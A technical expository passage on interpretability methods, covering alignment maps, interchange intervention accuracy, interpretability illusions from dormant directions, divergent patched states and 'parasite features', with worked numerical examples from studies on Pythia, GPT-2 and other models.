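Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, on indirect object identification. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

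Sutter and colleagues used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and swapped half of the dimensions in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a reversible network as the map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The map also fitted the algorithm to the fully trained 31M and 70M models, though less accurately than before their training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training, the hidden states of these small models become so concentrated in a few directions that it is hard to extract information from them with the map.

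The results varied somewhat across five versions of the 410M model trained from different random seeds. One version never learned the task, and the researchers could not find a good map for another, which they attribute to poor training of the map.

The 100% score on random weights is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of IIA, because a randomly initialised model has not learned English or any rule about the order of names. The map must have learned to recognise the name pattern from the information about the text that remains in the hidden state. The model's later layers then only turn the state the map selects into one of two names.

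### Names the map has not seen

In the main experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training and test data, but the same names did. The map could therefore have memorised facts about particular names, as the map for the conjunction network memorised labels. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they could no longer find a map that worked on the test data for the randomly initialised 410M model. They describe this failure in general terms in their discussion, but it didn't occur for the trained 410M model, where the reversible network still scored perfectly on new names and the rotation did reasonably well.

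This is a good reply to the most extreme reading of the experiments, because it shows that a high score on random weights can depend on reusing the same names, and that testing on new names can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise ask whether a variable that DAS finds exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it.

But the test is less useful for determining which algorithm a trained network uses. In the experiment with a, b and c, the objects were freshly drawn random vectors, so the test swaps almost always contained objects that were not in the map's training data, yet the wrong algorithm still fitted. A reversible network can learn a general procedure for comparing objects that also works on new ones.

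### Rocks, automata and networks

Philosophers of mind argued about a similar problem decades earlier. On one early view, a physical system implements a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that the transitions match. By this standard, a rock warming in the sun can implement a machine that alternates between states A and B. If the rock passes through four temperatures, we can map the first and third to A and the second and fourth to B.

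Geiger, Harding and Icard trace arguments of this kind to Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992). The arguments, if correct, would make implementation trivial. If almost any physical system implements almost any computation, we learn nothing about a brain from the fact that it implements a particular one.

Chalmers replied in the 1990s that implementation requires causal structure. A computation's state normally has several components, and he required each one to correspond to its own part of the physical system, with causal relations among the parts that match those among the components. The mapping for the rock fails this requirement because it treats the rock's whole state as a single unit. It also covers only the sequence of temperatures that occurred, so it doesn't specify what would have followed a different state.

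The theorem appears to get around this reply, because the algorithm's separate variables each have their own coordinate, and the match holds for all inputs and for every swap between them. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard it as an even stronger triviality argument than the old ones. A defender of Chalmers could still object that these coordinates are not parts of the network in the relevant sense. In the conjunction example, V's coordinate labels the entire hidden state, and changing it can change both neurons at once. This objection seems right to me about the example, but it restricts alignment maps, and someone still has to say what the restriction is.

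Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and consider it harmless. They want only a minimal notion of implementation, so they place further demands on explanation rather than look for such a restriction on implementation itself. They also suggest a positive reading, in which the proof is a recipe for controlling a network in the terms of any algorithm we like. They compare the theorem to results, usually welcomed, showing that any agent that behaves successfully in certain ways must contain a model of its environment.

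But this gives us the same kind of control as the override variable in the previous section, without telling us what steps the network takes. Our only reason for sending the combination (1, 3) to a state that outputs true was that the algorithm required it. The same construction would have worked for a rival algorithm that gives the opposite answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other two equality algorithms and for the name task. The difficulty of finding the maps therefore offers little protection against misleading fits.

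### The non-linear representation dilemma

The theorem doesn't apply if we allow only rotations, as most researchers already do. Algorithms can then fail to fit, as the strange algorithm for the conjunction network did. But a rotation can only find a variable that the network stores in a linear subspace. If the network stores it in some other way, the search will miss it, and a low score will look like evidence against a correct algorithm. If we allow non-linear maps to find such variables, incorrect algorithms fit as well. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

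Linear encoding is plausible because each layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's values, which makes information in a linear subspace easy to use. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that use linear maps to look for variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found this way helped predict how a model would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. That result is better support for linear encoding than a high IIA, because the predictions could have failed. Most of the other studies assume linear encoding, so their successes show that linear maps are often useful but don't rule out other encodings.

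The networks with a known algorithm provide weaker support than they seem to. Rotations identified the right algorithm there, but Sutter and colleagues had trained those networks to keep each variable in its own neurons, so a linear map was bound to find it. If a network develops its own encoding, a linear map may not find the variables.

Csordás and colleagues (2024) found an inconvenient encoding in small recurrent networks that they trained to repeat sequences. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single hidden state. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the hidden state is a sum of vectors, each of which encodes a symbol in its direction and the symbol's position in its order of magnitude. The encoding is called an "onion" representation because the large and small vectors are layered on top of each other.

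A simplified version shows why rotations fail on it. Let the symbols a and b have perpendicular directions, and let the first position have size 1 and the second size 0.1. The four sequences of length two are then

aa = (1.1, 0), ab = (1, 0.1), ba = (0.1, 1) and bb = (0, 1.1).

Suppose we want a subspace that holds only the first symbol. The states for ab and bb differ only in the first symbol, by (1, −1), so the subspace must contain all of that difference. The states for aa and ab differ only in the second symbol, by (0.1, −0.1), so the subspace must contain none of that difference. The second difference is a tenth of the first, so any linear subspace that contains one contains the other. A non-linear map can separate the positions by size.

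It is less clear how often this happens in large language models. Sutter and colleagues cite several findings as evidence of non-linear encoding, including that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. But a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so a rotation can isolate that plane and swap one day for another. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore count the days of the week as a multidimensional linear feature. They report no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

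Evidence of non-linear encoding can also depend on which variable researchers look for. Li and colleagues (2023) reported a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello. Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by asking whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. Researchers with independent reasons to expect linear encoding can restrict themselves to linear maps. Others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this. The same question arose earlier for probes, because a powerful classifier may learn to compute a property that the network doesn't use. Researchers proposed several remedies but didn't settle on one.

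The 410M Pythia model starts to do the name task at around training step 3,000. When the alignment map is a rotation, the score roughly follows the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests linear encoding, but they cannot turn the intuition into an argument, and the rotation sometimes scores higher than the model does. Reversible maps with one or two layers reach a perfect score only as training advances. With eight layers, the score is nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one before training begins. The choice between two and eight layers would therefore determine whether a researcher concludes that the model acquires the variable during training or has it from the start.

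## Interventions that activate unused pathways

Restricting alignment maps to rotations rules out the construction that fits any algorithm to any network, but swapping activations within a linear subspace can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along even a single direction can activate a part of the network that does nothing on ordinary inputs. The output then changes as if the researcher had found the variable that the network uses, which the paper calls an "interpretability illusion".

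### A network with three hidden units

Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. Its hidden units are

h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x,

and its output is 2·h2 + h3. The signal passes through h3. Nothing depends on h1, and h2 has a weight of 2 but is 0 for every input.

For a base input of x = 1 and a source input of x = 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h3 from the source into the base gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as we would expect if h3 holds x.

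Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 does not change h3. The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. For any base x and source x', the patch adds (x' − x)/2 to h2, the weight of 2 doubles this, and the output becomes x'. An algorithm with one variable that stores x therefore gets an IIA of 1 with this direction, as it does with h3.

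Makelov and colleagues explain this by splitting the direction into two parts:

- A direction is causally disconnected if we can set the hidden state's component along it to any value without changing the output. Here this is h1.
- A direction is dormant if replacing its component with values from other ordinary inputs makes almost no difference to the output, although some other value would. Here this is h2.

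Copying h1 alone does not change the output because the output does not depend on h1. Copying h2 alone does not change it either, because h2 is 0 on both inputs. But a patch along a mixture of the two does change the output, because it measures the difference between the inputs partly through h1 and then moves the state along the whole mixture, including h2. If we copy both units in full, the state is (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, so patching the single direction changes the output even though patching the whole plane that contains it does not.

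The patch has the largest effect when the direction mixes h1 and h2 equally. If the direction makes an angle a with h1, the patch adds (x' − x)·cos a·sin a to h2, and this amount is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove the same result for any disconnected direction combined with a perpendicular direction along which ordinary states never vary.

### A direction in GPT-2

They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Later layers can therefore use the output of earlier layers, even if the layers in between don't use it.

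The task was again indirect object identification, where the right answer is the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small finds it. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to find and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the position of the names, one in the hidden units of that MLP layer and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not occur in training. The base and source prompts differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the repeated name.

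The main measure was the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of the correct name against the repeated one. It averages about 3.5 without a patch, or odds of about 33 to 1. A reduction of 100% means that the average difference falls to zero, which corresponds to even odds, and a negative reduction means that the patch increased the average difference.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
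|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The null space of a matrix is the set of directions that it maps to zero. The 3,072 hidden units of this MLP layer affect the rest of the model only through an output matrix, W_out, which turns them into 768 numbers. The null space of W_out therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden state's total, and these are causally disconnected. The directions perpendicular to the null space make up the row space.

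This suggests two tests. The first is to remove the null-space part of a direction and patch along what remains. If the effect stays about the same, that is evidence against an illusion, but for the MLP direction it fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The second is to compare how well the null-space and row-space parts distinguish ordinary inputs. The null-space part separated the two name orders much better, even though only the row-space part could affect the output. The two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts.

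Makelov and colleagues changed the first test for the residual stream, because every direction in it is visible to at least one later component. They removed the part of the DAS direction that the three main name-copying heads cannot read, and the effect barely changed. The DAS direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They concluded that DAS had found a faithful direction here, and recommended using DAS mainly in the residual stream, where a signal cannot bypass the patched location.

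Their most informative control used an MLP layer with random weights. They trained a direction in its hidden units, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in the random layer's output to the real layer's output. The effect was even larger than with the trained weights. The random weights encode nothing about names, but the layer's hidden units still reflect the name order in the residual stream, and its output matrix can write in whatever direction the later heads read.

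Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such directions in most MLP layers that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream. They also found the problem in 100-dimensional subspaces, where removing the null-space part cut the effect in the MLP layer from 62% to 17%.

### Factual recall and rank-one edits

In a second experiment, they tried to change which facts the larger GPT-2 XL recalled. For example, they tried to make the model complete the base prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by patching in activations from the source prompt "The Colosseum is in". For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained directions in the hidden units of MLP layers. Patching along these directions often changed the answer, but patching the whole MLP layer or only the row-space part of the direction had almost no such effect.

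This helps explain an odd result about model editing. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix a·bᵀ to an MLP layer's W_out. For a hidden state u, this adds a multiple of a, (bᵀu)·a, to the layer's output. A patch along a direction v likewise adds a multiple of one fixed vector, W_out·v. Makelov and colleagues prove that for any given base and source, some rank-one edit adds exactly the same output as the patch.

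We can make such an edit to the small network by treating h1 and h2 as its MLP layer and h3 as the residual stream around it. The output weights of h1 and h2 are (0, 2). The patch from x = 5 into x = 1 raised the output by 4. Changing the weights to (4, 2) has the same effect at x = 1, since 4·1 + 2·0 + 1 = 5. The edit connects the disconnected unit h1 to the output. Unlike the patch, it is permanent, so it also affects other inputs, such as x = 2, which now gives 10.

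Conversely, they approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction. The two behaved very similarly in layers 20 to 35. Without the null-space part, the interventions raised the probability of the new answer by less than 0.001.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it. This is unsurprising if an edit can create its own route to the output. Creating a route is not a defect, because an edit is supposed to change the network, but it means that a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

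### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any direction in an MLP layer splits into a null-space part n and a row-space part r.
2. A patch along the direction moves the state by an amount that depends on how base and source differ along both n and r, but only the movement along r affects the output.
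3. The first diagnostic test treats a direction as illusory if patching along r alone has a much smaller effect.
4. A direction that everyone considers faithful can fail this test.
5. Such failures will be common, because inputs make hidden states vary in many ways and some of this variation will lie in a later null space.
6. Relying on the null space is therefore an ordinary fact about a network's geometry and does not show that an explanation is unfaithful.

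The first two premises are simple algebra. For the fourth, Wu and colleagues use h3 in the three-unit network. Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and its null-space part is (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that patching along the row-space part alone, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains.

This figure depends on using a vector with length less than 1. The test Makelov and colleagues describe patches the subspace spanned by the row-space part, so the vector must be rescaled to length 1. The output is then 5, and h3 passes. Rescaling therefore removes the gap, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the gap larger.

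The test still can't identify the faithful direction in this network. The supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has the same row-space part after rescaling, so it passes too. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is better than the result for h3. The reply's conclusion is therefore right, although its calculation doesn't quite show this.

The test does work if we again treat only h1 and h2 as the MLP layer. The null-space part of the direction then lies along h1 and the rest lies along h2, and patching h2 alone has no effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on where we draw the boundary between components. They show that we can rotate the coordinates of the three-unit network so that the "illusory" direction carries x, while the other two coordinates are disconnected and dormant. They reply that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix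 MLP units with the residual stream, and that there is good evidence that different kinds of component do different jobs.

Wu and colleagues prefer to say that the small network has more than one correct description. If we rotate h1 and h2 by 45 degrees, the network computes x − x + x, and patching the first term gives x' − x + x = x'. In their view, the patch reveals a real copy of x that another copy normally cancels.

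Makelov and colleagues also considered this possibility for GPT-2. They admit they have no definition of a true mechanism that would settle the question, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel exactly. The control with random weights supports their view, because training cannot have put a meaningful pair of signals in those weights.

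Wu and colleagues also question the experiments in their reply. They regard an intervention that flips 4.2% of predictions as having failed to find anything, and they report IIA values of around 85% in other work. They point out that the logit difference can shrink a lot without any change in behaviour. For instance, it falls by about 50% if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about the measure, but in these experiments the model typically gave the correct name a much higher probability than the other name. On a sentence with the average logit difference, a 46.7% reduction would take the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one component when several others send the same signal.

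Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. The algorithm that fits such a direction may just be "return the source's answer". The experiment shows that misleading directions exist, but it is weak evidence about what DAS would find with many training examples and separate test data.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got similar results, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, so there is little disagreement about the measurements. Their reply gives good reason not to reject a direction just because part of it lies in a null space. But it doesn't make the 46.7% effect evidence that the MLP layer normally carries the position of the names, because patching the whole layer has a slight effect in the opposite direction and random weights work even better.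 Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-authored the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which kept the original title, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

### States that the network never produces

No input to the three-unit network produces the patched state (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this problem more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the set of states that the network naturally produces for the class of inputs that the patch is meant to imitate.

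Three different patches from x = 5 into x = 1 all make the small network output 5:

| Direction | Patched state | Output | Input that produces this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | none |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | none |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | x = 5 |

h1 and h3 are always equal on ordinary inputs, so even copying only h3, the unit that carries the signal, creates a divergent state. The mismatch between h1 and h3 doesn't affect the output, so divergence alone isn't enough to show that a patch has used the wrong pathway.

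Divergence is also very hard to avoid when patching. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching never leaves a set of states only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. A convex set (one with no dents or holes) must therefore be a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Patching enough pairs of states from any other convex set will produce divergent states.

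Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models for three methods. The first adds the difference between two groups' average states, the second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rebuild states from a few active features), and the third is Boundless DAS, which also learns the size of the subspace. They compared natural and altered states using earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, the altered states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, since some divergence is harmless.

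### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The clearest harmless case is a change in the null space of the next matrix, because it doesn't affect the matrix's output. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any later computation by defining a behavioural null space, the set of changes that leave the computation's output the same for every state under consideration.

As another example, suppose a coordinate affects the output only through its sign, and is normally 2 when a second variable is low and 5 when that variable is high. Setting the coordinate to 2 when the second variable is high creates a new combination, but the output is unchanged because the sign is still positive.

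Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the researcher's claim. A change in the null space does not alter the matrix's total output, but it can alter what each weight contributes to that total, which matters if the claim is about individual weights.

Divergence becomes pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a unit, direction or subcircuit that is silent on natural states but influences the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with four inputs, h1 to h4, that feed three units:

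u1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network assigns a state to class A if u1 + u2 + u3 is above zero. Each class has two natural states. The intervention adds the average A state minus the average B state, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

| State | (h1, h2, h3, h4) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
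| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B states now count as class A, as a researcher would hope, but the first does so only through u3, which is zero for every natural state. The network never recognises class A this way for natural states, even though the result looks like support for a hypothesis about how it does.

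Activating a hidden pathway can also change the network's answers only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, whose score depends on u3 and a separate context value. For the first altered state, the network still answers A when the context value is below 0.75, but answers C above that. For natural states, it answers C only when the context value exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the intervention only at context values below 0.75 would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and note that ruling it out would require testing every possible context.

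Their appendix shows that the problem can arise without a learned direction. Suppose a network decides by the sign of

y = h1 − h2 + (h3 + h4)/2,

and h1 and h2 are equal on every ordinary input, so they cancel. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base, where y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, where y = −1. Copying only h2 gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The output flips to match the source, although h2 has no net effect on any natural decision. In the terms used earlier, h1 + h2 is disconnected and h1 − h2 is dormant, and the neuron h2 is an equal mixture of the two. Wu and colleagues were therefore right that ordinary patching can produce the same effect as DAS, but that makes ordinary patching less reliable and does nothing to vindicate the learned directions. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation like this is unlikely in practice.

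### Training patches to stay close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of the alignment map. For each swap, the algorithm says what values its variables should have afterwards. They collect natural states from inputs with those values and average them to get a target, h_CL. If ĥ is the patched state, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½·cos(ĥ, h_CL),

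where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The penalty is smaller when the patched state is closer to the target and points in a similar direction. Training then minimises the usual DAS loss plus the penalty multiplied by a chosen weight.

They tried this with Boundless DAS on a seven-billion-parameter language model. With small weights, divergence fell and IIA stayed about the same. This is encouraging because it means at least some of the original divergence was unnecessary. But the dataset contained few inputs with exactly the right values, so they had to generate suitable text for each swap, which may be difficult for less artificial tasks.

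A second version applies the penalty only within the subspaces matched to the algorithm's variables, and can replace the DAS loss. In a test on a small network that sorts artificial states into ten classes, earth mover's distance along the two relevant dimensions was 0.007 with the penalty alone and 0.032 with ordinary DAS. IIA was above 0.99 for both.

The more useful result is that the penalty gave a higher IIA when the alignment was trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 runs, greater divergence in training correlated with lower IIA on the other group (R² = 0.73). These runs mixed ordinary DAS, the penalty alone and a combination of the two, so some of the correlation may reflect other differences between the training methods.

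Grant and colleagues say that the penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it. The penalty also discourages harmless divergence, and they have no general way to distinguish harmless from pernicious cases. For now, they recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and test their interventions in a range of contexts.

The choice of target is another weakness. An average of natural states may not be natural, or even belong to the same class. In the example with classes A and B, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero, so the network does not assign it to class A. Grant and colleagues move the altered B states to this point to show that the switch to class A disappears once the divergence is gone. But the switch also disappears for the second B state, whose altered version used only u1, which the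 network also uses for a natural A state. A penalty that pulled patched states all the way to the average would undo both switches too, because the network does not assign the average to class A.

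## Parasite features: joining unrelated directions

The misleading patches in the previous section worked through a direction that is inactive on ordinary inputs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a way to pass the same test with two directions that may both be in regular use. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. An alignment map can join these directions even though the network does not connect them. Copying the property from one input to another then changes the output as an algorithm predicts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the resulting variable a parasite feature.

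The paper's main example is deliberately absurd. English verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are") but not in gender. Suppose someone proposes that a language model gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, so that it continues "the woman next to the counter" with "are". A competent model doesn't do this. Suppose we then add a neuron with no outgoing weights that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The model's outputs stay the same, but a map that mixes this neuron with the direction for verb number can make gender seem to control the verb.

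### Gender and number in two coordinates

We can check every swap by hand in a two-number version, which is not in the preprint. The hidden state is (g, n). The first number, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and later layers don't use it. The second, n, determines the verb, which is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1. The state is (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman", and both get a singular verb.

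Now we describe the state by the coordinates g and n − g. This is an invertible linear map, because adding the two coordinates gives back n. "Man" becomes (−1, 0) and "woman" becomes (1, −2). We match the first coordinate to the algorithm's gender variable and swap it. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the new coordinates are (1, 0), so g = 1 and n = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The swap holds n − g fixed, so raising g by 2 also raises n by 2.

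| Base | Source | Patched state (g, n) | Network's verb | Algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (1, 1) | plural | plural |
| woman | man | (−1, −3) | singular | singular |
| man | man | (−1, −1) | singular | singular |
| woman | woman | (1, −1) | singular | plural |

Both swaps that change the gender match the algorithm, although copying g alone would never affect the verb. The last row fails because patching "woman" with itself leaves the state unchanged under any alignment map.

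### When a linear map is enough

Sutter, Yao and colleagues define the two ingredients for an algorithm with one true-or-false variable. Here h is the hidden state on an ordinary input.

- A discriminative direction is a vector u of length 1 that separates the inputs. For some threshold c > 0, uᵀh is above c whenever the variable is true and below −c whenever it is false.
- A steering direction is a vector v of length 1 that controls the output. For some threshold t > 0, any state with vᵀh above t produces the output that the algorithm gives when the variable is true, and any state with vᵀh below −t produces the output for false.

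An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it makes the algorithm fit by using differences along one direction, u, to move the state along another, v, even though u and v are causally independent in the network. In the example, u is the g axis and v is the n axis.

Their theorem says when an invertible linear map can do this. It uses three measurements of the ordinary states. The gap is the smallest distance between the size of vᵀh and the threshold t. The reach is the largest size of vᵀh. The spread is the largest difference along u between two states with the same value of the variable. If u and v are not parallel and

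gap / spread > (reach + t) / (2c),

then a suitable map exists. In words, each group of inputs must be compact along u, and the two groups must be far enough apart, relative to the distances along v.

The proof constructs the map, which moves the base along v by k times the difference between source and base along u. If the two inputs differ in the variable, they are more than 2c apart along u, so the state moves by more than 2ck. For even the farthest state to pass the opposite threshold, 2ck has to be at least reach + t. If the two inputs have the same value, the state moves by at most k times the spread, and that product has to be less than the gap so that the state doesn't cross a threshold. When the inequality holds, one value of k can meet both conditions.

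Suppose that the size of g varies between words from 0.9 to 1.1, and that c = 0.8 and t = 0.5. The gap is then 0.5, the reach is 1 and the spread is 0.2. The left side of the inequality is 2.5 and the right side is about 0.94, so any k between those values works, including the k = 1 used in the map above.

None of these conditions depends on whether the network connects u to v. Sutter, Yao and colleagues cite this as a further argument against parasite features, since a test that accepts any pair of directions meeting the conditions can't identify which pairs the network uses together.

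The theorem as stated is slightly too strong. It concludes that the network and the algorithm agree on every pair of base and source, but the example satisfies the inequality and still fails when the base and source are both "woman". The proof shows that a swap between inputs of the same class leaves the network's output unchanged. The conclusion follows only if that output already matches the algorithm's, which the conditions do not guarantee. The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that the network solves the task, as the theorem about unrestricted maps did. The result for swaps between classes doesn't depend on this assumption.

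### Why rotations have less room

A rotation has to measure and move along the same direction. The patch has its largest effect at 45 degrees, as in the three-unit network of the previous section. At that angle, patching "woman" into "man" raises n only from −1 to 0, and the verb does not become plural. If the values of g were −2 and 2 instead, patching along the same direction would raise n by 2, and the patch would succeed.

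The version of the theorem for rotations has stricter conditions. It requires c > reach + t, because a rotation can't amplify a small difference along u into a large movement along v. The spread along u and the corresponding spread along v must also add up to less than twice the gap. (The published proof uses the direction of u − v, which moves the output the wrong way. With u + v, the proof works under the same conditions.) Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes parasite features harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

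### Making gender control the verb

In their experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a map only a little more flexible than a rotation. It first rotates the hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. A swap replaces only the first coordinate. The linear step lets the map measure along one direction in a plane and move the state along another, as the map for "man" and "woman" did.

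They trained this map on Pythia-1B, using 400 sentence pairs and the hidden state at the last token of the subject, and tested it on 50 new pairs. They scored it with a measure that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) introduced in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of interpretability methods on linguistic tasks. The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a patch multiplies the odds of the predicted kind of word against the original kind. A score of 0 means the odds did not change, and a score of 3 means they rose about twentyfold.

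The map had strong effects in many layers, most of all in layer 4. Plain rotations had much weaker effects. The result therefore gives much less reason to doubt alignments that use plain rotations, as most published ones do.

In Qwen2-1.5B, the best scores were 2.83 for the more flexible map and 2.03 for the rotation. In GPT-2 medium, however, the rotation did just as well, with a best score of 2.53 against 2.46, and in layer 14 it scored 2.31 against 1.08. Every rotation is also a map of the more flexible kind, with a linear step that changes nothing, so the best flexible map must fit the training objective at least as well as the best rotation. Training probably missed better flexible maps in GPT-2 medium, and some of the differences elsewhere may have the same cause. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open whether rotations find parasite features in GPT-2 medium.

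These effects are smaller than those for real agreement. In Pythia-6.9B, *CausalGym* gives DAS scores of 4.18 for gender agreement and 4.93 to 5.82 for subject-verb agreement, though the models differ too much for a close comparison.

The score is also weaker evidence than agreement with the algorithm would be. It measures how far the odds moved, not whether a plural verb became more likely than a singular one. If the odds were 50 to 1 in favour of the singular, a patch with a score of 2.83 would still leave them at about 3 to 1. For pairs of the same gender, the training target was no change in the odds, whereas the algorithm predicts a plural verb whenever the source is feminine, even if the base is too. The experiment shows that a map can use gender to shift the odds between singular and plural verbs, but not that the proposed algorithm fits the model on all pairs.

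A second task uses two properties that both matter in ordinary language. Llama-3.1-8B classifies the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The adjectives determine the answer, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to treat entertainment nouns as positive and food nouns as negative. On nouns and adjectives not seen in training, swapping between the two kinds of noun gave a score of 3.6, meaning the odds of the predicted label rose about 37-fold. Testing on new words exposed some of the misleading non-linear maps for the name task, but it does not expose this one.

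### The carry in two-digit addition

Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard the parasite features in these algorithms as harmless because nobody would seriously propose the algorithms. A parasite feature matters when the algorithm is plausible. Their example is a variable that *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, proposed for addition. The variable is true when the last digits of the two numbers add up to more than 9, in which case the algorithm adds one to the tens.

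With "27 plus 64" as the base, the variable is true and the answer is 91. With "18 plus 11" as the source, the variable is false. Replacing the variable's base value with its source value should change the answer from 91 to 81.

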